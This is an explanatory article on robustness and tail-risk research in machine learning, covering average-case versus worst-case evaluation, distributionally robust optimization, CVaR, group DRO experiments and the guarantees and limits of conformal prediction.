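# Robustness and tail-risk research within machine learning

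## The charge that machine learning ignores rare failures

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Safety engineers, AI safety researchers and now many machine learning researchers argue that the field builds and ranks these systems by average performance, and so neglects rare but very harmful failures. Robustness research and tail-risk research both bear on this complaint. Robustness research studies how well a trained program, or model, performs when the conditions of use differ from the examples it learned from. Tail-risk research studies the rare outcomes at the extreme, or tail, of a distribution, in this case the worst ones.

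### Where the average comes in

In supervised learning, the most familiar kind, developers collect examples and pair each with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "pedestrian". A loss function turns each of the model's errors into a number. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes training as the adjustment of millions or billions of numerical parameters to make that loss small. In the standard form, with n examples, the algorithm looks for the parameters θ that minimize

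L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the loss for that one example. Every example has the weight 1/n. A kind of case that makes up 5% of the data therefore carries 5% of the weight, and a kind that never appears in the data carries none.

To judge the result, developers set aside some of the data before training and usually report the model's mean score on this held-out test set as the main result. That score predicts performance in use only if the training cases, the test cases and the cases the model is later used on are all drawn independently from one source (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). Under that assumption, theory can bound the loss on new cases. The National Academies point out that the assumptions behind such guarantees do not hold in practice. Even when they do hold, a bound on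 the average loss allows terrible results on a small share of cases.

Average-case evaluation judges a model by its mean score on cases from the same source as its training data, while worst-case evaluation judges it by the hardest case in a stated set. Computer scientists have traditionally preferred worst-case evaluation. They call a problem hard if some instances of it are hard, even if the rest are easy. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) places classical supervised learning at the average-case end of this spectrum, and adversarial machine learning and robust optimization near the worst-case end.

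Average accuracy can conceal failures on rare cases. Suppose 95% of a model's traffic is common cases, which it gets right 98% of the time, and 5% is rare cases, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. In 10,000 cases it makes 190 mistakes on the 9,500 common ones and 200 on the 500 rare ones, so 5% of the traffic produces more than half the errors. A second model that gets 99.5% of common cases and 40% of rare ones right ranks higher, with an overall accuracy of 96.5%, although it fails on 300 rare cases instead of 200. If each rare mistake does a hundred times the damage of a common one, the second model does about 50% more damage than the first. A developer trying to raise the average gains as much from improving accuracy on common cases by one percentage point as from improving it on rare cases by nineteen.

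The same arithmetic applies during training. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) describe how rare cases contribute less to the gradient, which determines the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, because of their low prevalence. Their clinical vignettes, which include emergencies with atypical symptoms that a model recognizes too late, illustrate this mechanism but do not measure how often it causes harm. Rare cases can still influence training, because an example that the model gets badly wrong usually contributes more to the gradient than one it already gets right.

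*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) compared models that predict when a robot is about to fail. Logistic regression, a simple method that separates the classes with a straight boundary, reached a reasonable F1 score of 0.853. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures that the model caught.) But it missed 14.9% of the high-severity failures, each of which the study counted as five times as bad as a deviation from the path. XGBoost, a method that can learn more complicated boundaries, caught nearly all the high-severity failures without any special weighting by severity. Giving severe failures more weight in training helped logistic regression the most, but it also led to more false alarms about minor events. An overall score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model misses many severe failures.

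### Who makes the charge

The strongest version of the charge blames the field's structure rather than anyone's carelessness. Models are trained on an average over examples and tested on an average over more examples from the same source. Journals, conferences and leaderboards (public rankings of models by their score on a fixed test) reward a good average, and a company that picks the top model inherits all those choices. At every step, a catastrophe counts in proportion to how often it happens, so one that has not happened yet does not count.

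Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, makes this charge himself. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes him as saying that in machine learning "the focus has generally been on the average-case accuracy of the system", whereas engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. Dietterich sat on the committee behind the National Academies report. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired it, told the same audience that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want error rates of 10⁻⁹. The report finds that current components rely on "statistical assumptions that discount rare events".

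The National Academies illustrate the gap with an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. An error rate of 3% is thirty million times 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough, because the 3% counts mistakes per photograph by one component, while 10⁻⁹ is a target for a whole system. The committee does not expect a classifier to close the gap alone, and suggests that engineers add sensors such as radar, or safeguards that detect faults, so that the system can meet a standard its parts cannot. The contrast in habits remains, but the factor of thirty million does not measure how far machine learning has fallen short.

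Researchers who worry about advanced AI make the charge more starkly. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* opens with the example of an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe but must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm. Training for average performance may fail to control the probability of such a suggestion. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% success rate, excellent in most of AI, could still conceal a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1%. The argument depends on losses being fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events can outweigh all the rest combined. A sample that happens to miss those events will greatly understate the average loss.

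In a pilot study, Navaie also coded ten papers on AI alignment (the effort to keep capable systems' goals and behavior compatible with human values) and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the pilot included no mainstream papers for comparison. It is too small to give a reliable estimate of how common such reporting is, but it suggests that even researchers who care about catastrophe do not always report the worst case.

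Others see the neglect in how research is planned. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observed that incentives rarely favor designing for rare events outside prior experience. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that the field lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage long-tail risks.

The charge has persisted as models have changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents that carry out tasks for users. On twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about benchmarks that record a model's best performance and hide its worst. The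 problem becomes more pressing as use grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) notes that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behavior will occur. An output with a chance of one in a hundred million would occur about ten times in every billion queries.

The criticism that machine learning neglects rare failures is somewhat awkward because much of it appears alongside new research on those failures. The critics are often machine learning researchers publishing a way to measure them.

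### Four problems under one name

Part of the dispute arises because people use "rare failure" to mean at least four different problems, and a method that solves one may not help with another.

Developers know about some rare cases, such as an uncommon variant of an eye disease, and usually have a little data on them. They can collect more examples, give those examples more weight or report the score on them separately. Azhir and colleagues propose the weighting and the separate reporting. They want structured deliberation to settle the weights, since how much a rare patient should count is an ethical choice.

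Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The new cases need not be rare. If a hospital buys scanners from another manufacturer, every image changes. The National Academies cite studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines. They also describe a racing drone that beat a human champion by half a second, then lost easily to human pilots after a small change to the track. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too improbable to show up in random sampling may become much more likely once the inputs change.

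When an attacker chooses the input, how often a failure occurs in ordinary use is no longer a useful guide to its risk. In 2018 researchers put specially designed stickers on stop signs and caused a vision model to classify them as speed limit signs. An attacker can produce that pattern at will, even though it might never appear in ordinary traffic. An input altered on purpose to cause a failure is called an adversarial example. Anyone who claims a defense against such inputs has to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

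The hardest cases are unforeseen. Nassim Taleb uses the term "black swan" for high-impact events outside what prior experience led people to expect. Developers have no examples of such events to reweight and no list of them to test against. Dietterich advises building an outer loop that detects novelty, after which people and automated processes gather new data, retrain the system and check it again. Dietterich's example of novelty, a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar animal or vehicle, is a mild one, because engineers can foresee that something unfamiliar will turn up even if they cannot say what.

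Real accidents do not always fit one category. In 2018 an autonomous Uber vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. A person pushing a bicycle may be scarce in training data but is foreseeable, so the crash is good evidence that known rare cases can kill but poor evidence about black swans.

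### What a defense of the field would have to show

A reply to the charge has to answer four questions:

1. Do researchers study the tail?
2. Does the training objective or the metric give it weight?
3. Do decisions, such as whether to release a model, depend on the result?
4. Do the failures under study include severe ones that nobody listed in advance?

Few informed critics would answer no to the first question. The National Academies themselves list robustness among areas of active research, and *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* traces work on strategic evasion back to early spam filters and intrusion detectors. A long bibliography is therefore a weak defense, because it does not answer the other three questions.

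Research on uncertainty is meant to address the tail, since it aims to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but it often uses a metric that gives the tail little weight. This metric is AUROC, the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, objects that the many samples on which a model behaves predictably dominate this score. A method can score well across a dataset and still miss the one confident error that a user relies on.

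A company might publish a robustness score but still choose which model to ship by mean accuracy or price. Detecting this would require evidence about how the company made the choice.

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) observe that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only when a test set captures the failure it causes. Spurious correlations are patterns that help a model on its training data for the wrong reasons. For example, a classifier that tells cows from camels by the color of the ground fails on a cow in the desert. The literature on these correlations is large. Bell and Wang's search returned 713 papers, and about a quarter of a random sample proved relevant. But infinitely many functions fit the same training data perfectly, and developers have little control over which one the algorithm finds, so a model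 may also fail in cases that no test includes.

A failure can be "unlisted" because nobody listed the input that causes it or because nobody thought to define the harm. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability that a model M behaves catastrophically on an input x drawn from a distribution D, written P(C(M(x)) = 1), where C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. Success would remove the need to find the dangerous inputs first. Undefined harms would remain a problem because someone must still build C, and the center acknowledges that it does not know how to build one with the properties it needs.

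The evidence on these questions comes in several forms, and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | That an objective gives the tail weight, and what protection follows from stated assumptions | Whether developers use the method, and what happens outside the assumptions |
| Simulations and experiments | Whether a method reduces a chosen kind of failure, and what it costs in average performance | Whether the chosen failures resemble those in use |
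| Benchmarks and leaderboards | Which failures the field measures and rewards | Whether a better rank changes any decision |
| Estimates of rare failure in use | How often a defined failure occurs, sometimes below what a test set could reveal | Failures that nobody defined |
| Research agendas | That researchers named a problem, and when | Whether anyone then worked on it |
| Counts of papers and workshops | How much attention a topic receives | Whether the work affects how people build or release systems |
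| Company red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries | Whether a severe finding changed or delayed a release | Failures outside the search, and findings the company kept private |
| Case studies of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal | Whether research on altered inputs bears on failures of aim | How common such failures are in use |

Decisions are the hardest of these matters to document. Academic papers seldom record what anyone did with a result, and companies choose which of their tests to publish. There may be no public record that a company went ahead with a release despite a bad finding, or that it cancelled one.

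## Theory: minimax methods and distributionally robust optimization

Statisticians had worst-case objectives decades before machine learning had leaderboards. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, treated the choice of a procedure as a game against nature. The statistician picks a decision rule d, nature picks the true state of the world s, and the statistician pays the risk R(d, s), which is the expected loss of that rule in that state. Wald's minimax criterion selects the rule that minimizes

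max_s R(d, s).

The criterion does not use probabilities for the states, so a rare state has as much influence as a common one. The drawback is that a very remote possibility can determine the choice.

Suppose two models face the same ten cases. Model A has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15, and model B has a loss of 3 on every case. A's mean loss is 2, so A is better on average. If an adversary can pick any one of the ten cases, A's worst loss is 15 and B's is 3, so B is the minimax choice. Most of the methods below fall between these two criteria, depending on how much freedom they give the adversary.

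In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber gave nature a limited budget. In Huber's contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a distribution P that the statistician has in mind, and the remaining share ε comes from a distribution R that may be anything at all:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

Huber wanted estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to future cases in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. They assume that the training data are clean but that a share ε of the cases in use may be arbitrary. The worst expected loss is then (1 − ε) times the mean loss plus ε times the largest possible loss. If A can never lose more than 15, contamination of 10% raises its worst expected loss to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3, and B ranks higher. If losses are unbounded, the worst expected loss is infinite for any ε above zero,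 so the criterion cannot rank models.

### The distributionally robust objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single data distribution of ordinary, average-loss training with an ambiguity set 𝒰, the set of distributions against which the developer wants protection, and looks for parameters θ that solve

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒰} E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

Researchers often describe the inner maximization as the choice of an imaginary adversary, who sees the model and then picks the least favorable distribution in 𝒰. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a merchant who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It presents the approach as a compromise between averaging over a single distribution, which may be wrong, and guarding against the worst single outcome, which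 can be too cautious to be practical. Where the compromise falls between these two depends on the choice of 𝒰.

With an f-divergence, the adversary reweights cases. It multiplies the weight of training example i by some rᵢ ≥ 0, where the multipliers average 1 and must satisfy

(1/n) Σ f(rᵢ) ≤ δ.

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so leaving the weights alone costs nothing, and δ is the budget. The adversary does best by raising the weight of cases with above-average losses. For small budgets and smooth f, according to Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, the worst-case loss is approximately

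mean loss + √(2δ · variance of the losses / f″(1)).

The objective therefore penalizes models whose losses vary widely. With f(r) = (r − 1)², model A's worst-case loss is 2 + 4.38√δ for small δ, and B's stays at 3. B has the lower worst-case loss once δ passes about 0.05, when the adversary has raised the weight of the loss of 15 by only about two-thirds. But the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are already in the data. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, some common f-divergences, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, exclude every distribution that gives any probability to an outcome absent from the reference data.

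With a Wasserstein set, the adversary moves cases instead of reweighting them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the first into the second. Within a radius δ, the adversary can shift every image slightly or a few images a long way. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives ordinary training and a large enough radius gives full worst-case optimization. For several standard linear models, if the adversary can move inputs but cannot change labels, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus δ‖θ‖, so minimizing it is ordinary training with a familiar penalty on large parameters. Blanchet and colleagues give other examples of common methods that are distributionally robust in a precise sense, so many developers already get a little of this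 protection without calling it that. Adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately altered inputs, is a related minimax problem.

Developers who can name the subpopulations they worry about can restrict the adversary to changing the proportions of those groups. The ambiguity set then contains every mixture of the groups. Expected loss is linear in the proportions, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, and the objective becomes

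min_θ max_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

where P_g is the distribution of cases in group g. This is group DRO. A group that makes up 1% of the data can determine the result if its loss is the highest.

Small balls around the training data are poorly suited to handling changes in the mix of subpopulations. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explain that after such a change, the new distribution can be far from the old one by the standard distances, even though it contains only familiar kinds of people or objects. A ball wide enough to include the new distribution would also include many implausible ones, and the model would lose accuracy by guarding against them.

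### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 20%, model A's two worst cases have losses of 15 and 2, so its CVaR is 8.5. Model B's CVaR is 3, so B ranks first by CVaR even though A ranks first by average loss.

CVaR is also a distributionally robust objective. For n equally weighted cases,

CVaR_α = max_w Σ wᵢℓᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

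In this dual form, each case starts with a weight of 1/n, and the adversary may multiply it by at most 1/α. To maximize the average loss, the adversary raises the weight on the largest loss to the cap, then the weight on the next largest, until the weights add up to 1. In the example the cap is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so half the weight goes on the loss of 15 and half on the loss of 2, which gives 8.5 again. At α = 1 the adversary cannot change the weights, and CVaR is the mean. Once α falls to 1/n, all the weight can go on the single worst case. For model A, CVaR exceeds 3 at every α below two-thirds, so the preference for B does not depend on the choice of 20%.

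The equivalence extends beyond CVaR. Kuhn and colleagues describe a theorem from mathematical finance showing that any risk measure that meets a short list of consistency conditions equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Choosing how averse to be to bad outcomes is then the same as choosing an ambiguity set. Reinforcement learning researchers also use CVaR to judge policies by their worst outcomes.

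Chen and colleagues compare CVaR with Huber's model. The CVaR adversary deletes easy cases, up to a share 1 − α of the total, while Huber's adversary adds new ones. Deleting easy cases gives the observed failures more weight, but CVaR's main limitation is that it cannot add a failure missing from the data. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it does not appear, the sample's CVaR will not reflect it, however small α is.

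### Rare cases and bad data

Robust statistics and distributionally robust training have similar names and both owe something to Huber, but they treat extreme cases in opposite ways. Suppose model A's loss of 15 comes from a typing error in the label. A robust statistician would discount that loss, and the other nine average about 0.56. CVaR training at α = 20% would give the mislabeled example half the total weight.

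Blanchet and colleagues attribute the difference between robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to timing. In robust statistics, the data are contaminated before the decision, so the statistician tries to undo the contamination by solving a min-min problem, which fits the model to the most favorable clean distribution that could lie behind the data. In DRO, the distribution changes after the decision, when the model is already in use, so the developer solves a min-max problem to prepare for the least favorable distribution.

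Discounting high-loss examples is reasonable when they are errors, and emphasizing them is reasonable when they are rare but valid cases, but real datasets often contain both. A mislabeled photograph and a correctly labeled photograph of an unusual animal can both produce a high loss, and a developer can't tell them apart from the loss alone. Discounting both makes the model neglect rare cases, while emphasizing both trains it to reproduce errors. Averaging the loss over known groups helps somewhat, because a few wrong labels have little effect on the average of a large group, though they matter much more in a group of fifty examples.

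### Group DRO and the regularization it needed

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on large neural networks. Each of their three datasets contained a misleading pattern that held for most examples. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, models had to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and sentence pairs containing words such as "never" were usually contradictions. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a model handles worst.

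Ordinary training gave an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Switching to group DRO with the usual training settings helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI.

This happens because a large network can fit nearly every training example. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, so are the average and the maximum over groups, and the adversary has no high-loss group to emphasize. The failures on rare groups appear only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters and, separately, stopped training early.

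| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training, usual settings | Group DRO, usual settings | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When the models for the two image tasks could no longer fit all their training data, ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups. Group DRO protected that accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) later found that weakening any of several forms of regularization widened the gap between worst-group accuracy on training data and on test data.

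The researchers also compared group DRO with the simpler remedy of sampling every group equally often. Equal sampling brought worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after a wider search for good settings. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and group DRO keeps shifting weight toward those with the highest current loss, while equal sampling fixes the weights in advance.

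These results answer part of the criticism of the field, because they show that a training objective can give weight to rare cases and that the effect can be large. But the rare cases were all already known, and the researchers had a group label for every training example.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied classification using f-divergence sets without groups. They proved that minimizing the worst-case error rate selects the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case rate stays below 100%.

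If the score is the error rate, every case has a loss of 0 or 1. The adversary gains equally from every mistake, so the worst-case rate depends only on the number of mistakes. The same is true of CVaR at α = 20%, where an ordinary error rate of 4% becomes 20% and one of 5% becomes 25%, so the ranking stays the same.

Developers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, and Hu and colleagues proved two more theorems for that case. If the model can represent any function and the developer knows the true training distribution, the robust objective has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a model that outputs a single number, as in yes-or-no classification, any parameters at which robust training settles are also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. This loss reacts more strongly to large errors,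 so the model is more sensitive to outliers, but it is still fitted to the training distribution.

DRO can still be useful despite these theorems, because their assumptions don't always hold. The equivalence for error rates requires every mistake to count the same. Models A and B switch ranks under CVaR because their losses differ in severity, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't record that difference, so no one can optimize for it. The theorems also assume that the adversary can reweight each case independently. They no longer apply if it has to reweight whole groups, which is the remedy Hu and colleagues propose.

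They tested it with linear models on eight datasets, using 50 random splits of each. On blood donor data, ordinary training had an error rate of 22.4%, which rose to 62.3% under the worst permitted change in class proportions. Unstructured DRO reduced the worst-case error to 53.5%. The grouped version reduced it to 36.7%, but had an ordinary error rate of 33.4%. Across the eight datasets, the grouped version had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven. The worst case was measured under the same kind of shift that the method trained against, so the experiment shows that the method can protect against a specified kind of shift but provides little evidence about others.

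### Simple data balancing as a rival

If some groups have too few examples, a developer could just even out the numbers. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this approach with group DRO on Sagawa's three datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is held back for such choices.

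The crudest method discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this left 224 images, less than 5% of the training set, but the method still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. Across the four datasets it averaged 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training. It took about five minutes per pass through the data, while group DRO took 39. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. Without that dataset, discarding examples averages slightly higher. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words in MultiNLI affect only a small share of examples, so strict balancing discards too much useful data to fix a mild problem.

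Settings mattered at least as much as the objective. When the researchers selected settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and by 10.4 points for the method that discarded examples. Ordinary training, tuned for the worst group, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues had obtained from a narrower search. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to robust objectives may therefore come from using group labels in the validation data to pick a model. Developers can change how they select a model more easily than how they train it, but if they select by the average, they can lose much of the benefit of a robust objective.

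### Results from 2026

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared CVaR training with ordinary training on seven medical, image and text datasets. When they used no group labels, even for choosing settings, CVaR training had higher worst-group accuracy on three datasets and lower on four. On MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records, its worst-group accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training. CVaR training reached 76.3% when the researchers used patients' race to choose the settings, which fits what Idrissi and colleagues found about validation labels.

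They also tested what happens when developers know only some of the relevant groups. For CivilComments, they revealed one identity category, such as comments that mention Muslims, and measured accuracy across all the categories. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on which category they revealed, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO scored about 70% with only race or only gender revealed, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. An incomplete list of groups was much better than none in these tests, perhaps because some of the same misleading patterns affected both the known and unknown groups.

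Chen and colleagues combined group DRO with Huber contamination, so that the adversary could change the group proportions and add some difficult cases that the groups did not capture. On CivilComments, a linear classifier with ordinary training reached 89.1% accuracy on average but only 2.2% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 23.0% with CVaR training, 45.6% with group DRO and 51.6% with the combined method. The best result is still about as accurate as random guessing on a yes-or-no question, although the researchers deliberately used a simple model to isolate the effect of the objective.

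In another of their experiments, models trained on house prices in eastern California predicted prices in the west. CVaR training reduced the average error on the worst 2% of predictions only from $277,000 to $272,000, and its overall average error was slightly higher than that of ordinary training. The contamination method reduced the worst-2% error to $239,000 and had the lowest overall average error. A model that gives more weight to its worst cases in one region will not necessarily do well on the worst cases in another.

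None of these experiments shows whether a worst-group score has ever affected a decision to release a product.

### Who chooses the ambiguity set

DRO's guarantee covers only the distributions in the ambiguity set, so whoever chooses the set decides which failures count. In group DRO, researchers choose the groups from what they already know about misleading patterns. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave the grouping to the user. Other methods require someone to set a radius or a contamination level, which the training data cannot determine. Chen and colleagues note that clean training data contain no information about how contaminated future data will be. They choose the level by testing on validation data, so the protection depends on the kinds of change those data include.

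The cases an uncertainty set excludes depend on its type. Kullback-Leibler sets leave out cases unlike any in the training data. Wasserstein sets include new cases, but only within a limited average distance of the old ones, and the developer must choose how to measure distance. Pixel-by-pixel distance, for example, can be small between two images that show different situations.

Group DRO does not account for groups that nobody has defined. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that every division of a population into two or more groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already solves the group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group suffers, and results on CivilComments and CheXpert suggest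 that many do not. But developers cannot check accuracy on a group they have not defined.

Huber's set is the only one here that admits arbitrary events, so its worst-case loss is infinite whenever losses are unbounded. To keep it finite, Chen and colleagues use the data to draw a boundary around the bulk of the training distribution and let the adversary add cases only inside it. A separate term covers everything outside the boundary, but it depends on how heavy the losses will be in actual use, which the developer generally cannot learn from the training data. A black swan would most likely fall outside the boundary, where the guarantee depends on an assumption about those losses.

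Even inside the set, the adversary can only maximize the loss function that someone wrote. The usual loss for a toxicity classifier depends on the probability the model gave to the right label. If the model is equally confident that a mild insult and a credible death threat are harmless, both incur the same loss, so the adversary does not favor the threat over the insult.

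## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees and what it cannot

Unlike robust objectives, which change how developers train a model, conformal prediction leaves training as it is. It gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The share of cases in which the set contains the true answer is called coverage, and the method aims to keep coverage at or above a stated level. Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald studied sets of this kind in the 1940s. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the modern method from the late 1990s. It works with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

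### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version that developers use most is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold back n other cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse an answer y fits the model's prediction for input x. If the answer is a number, the score can be the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. If it is a label, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave to that label.
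3. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its true answer, and sort the scores.
4. Take as the threshold q the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, output every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose the model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg. For a patient with a predicted fall of 12 mmHg, the prediction set runs from 6 to 18 mmHg.

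The proof that this works assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. If the new case's score, computed with its true answer, is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is in one of the first 90 positions, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α, and ties cannot lower it.

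The proof doesn't require a good model. A poor model has large calibration errors, so its sets are wide, but they still have the promised coverage. Users also don't have to list the possible failures in advance, because the 10% includes misses from any cause, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases.

The probability also averages over the calibration cases that the developer could have drawn. For any one calibration set, the true coverage can be higher or lower than 90%. With 99 cases and no ties, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and falls below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) concludes from simulations that with 100 calibration points the standard guarantee is no longer a useful indicator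 of the coverage a developer will get.

The remedy in Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, is to run the method at a stricter error rate. Under Vovk's simplest formula, a developer with 1,000 calibration cases who wants to be 95% sure that the true error rate is at most 10% would set α to 6.1%. With 99 cases, α would have to be lowered by 12 percentage points, which is more than the entire 10% allowance, although Vovk also gives a sharper version of the formula.

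### An average over cases

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all cases that might arrive. Suppose one group makes up 2% of cases and its prediction sets never contain the right answer. If the method covers everyone else 91.8% of the time, overall coverage is 0.98 × 91.8% + 0.02 × 0%, or about 90%, and the guarantee holds. Any group whose share of cases is at most α could go entirely uncovered in this way.

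*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Vovk describes a method with an advertised error rate of 5% that errs on 10% of men and no women.

Misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across inputs. If every interval has the same width, they will concentrate where the model's errors are largest, which is often among unusual inputs. An example in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows that trying to keep the sets small can make this worse. The input and the answer are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. For the most typical inputs, the disc covers the answer about 97% of the time. The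 disc doesn't extend to the most extreme 3% of inputs, so their coverage is zero.

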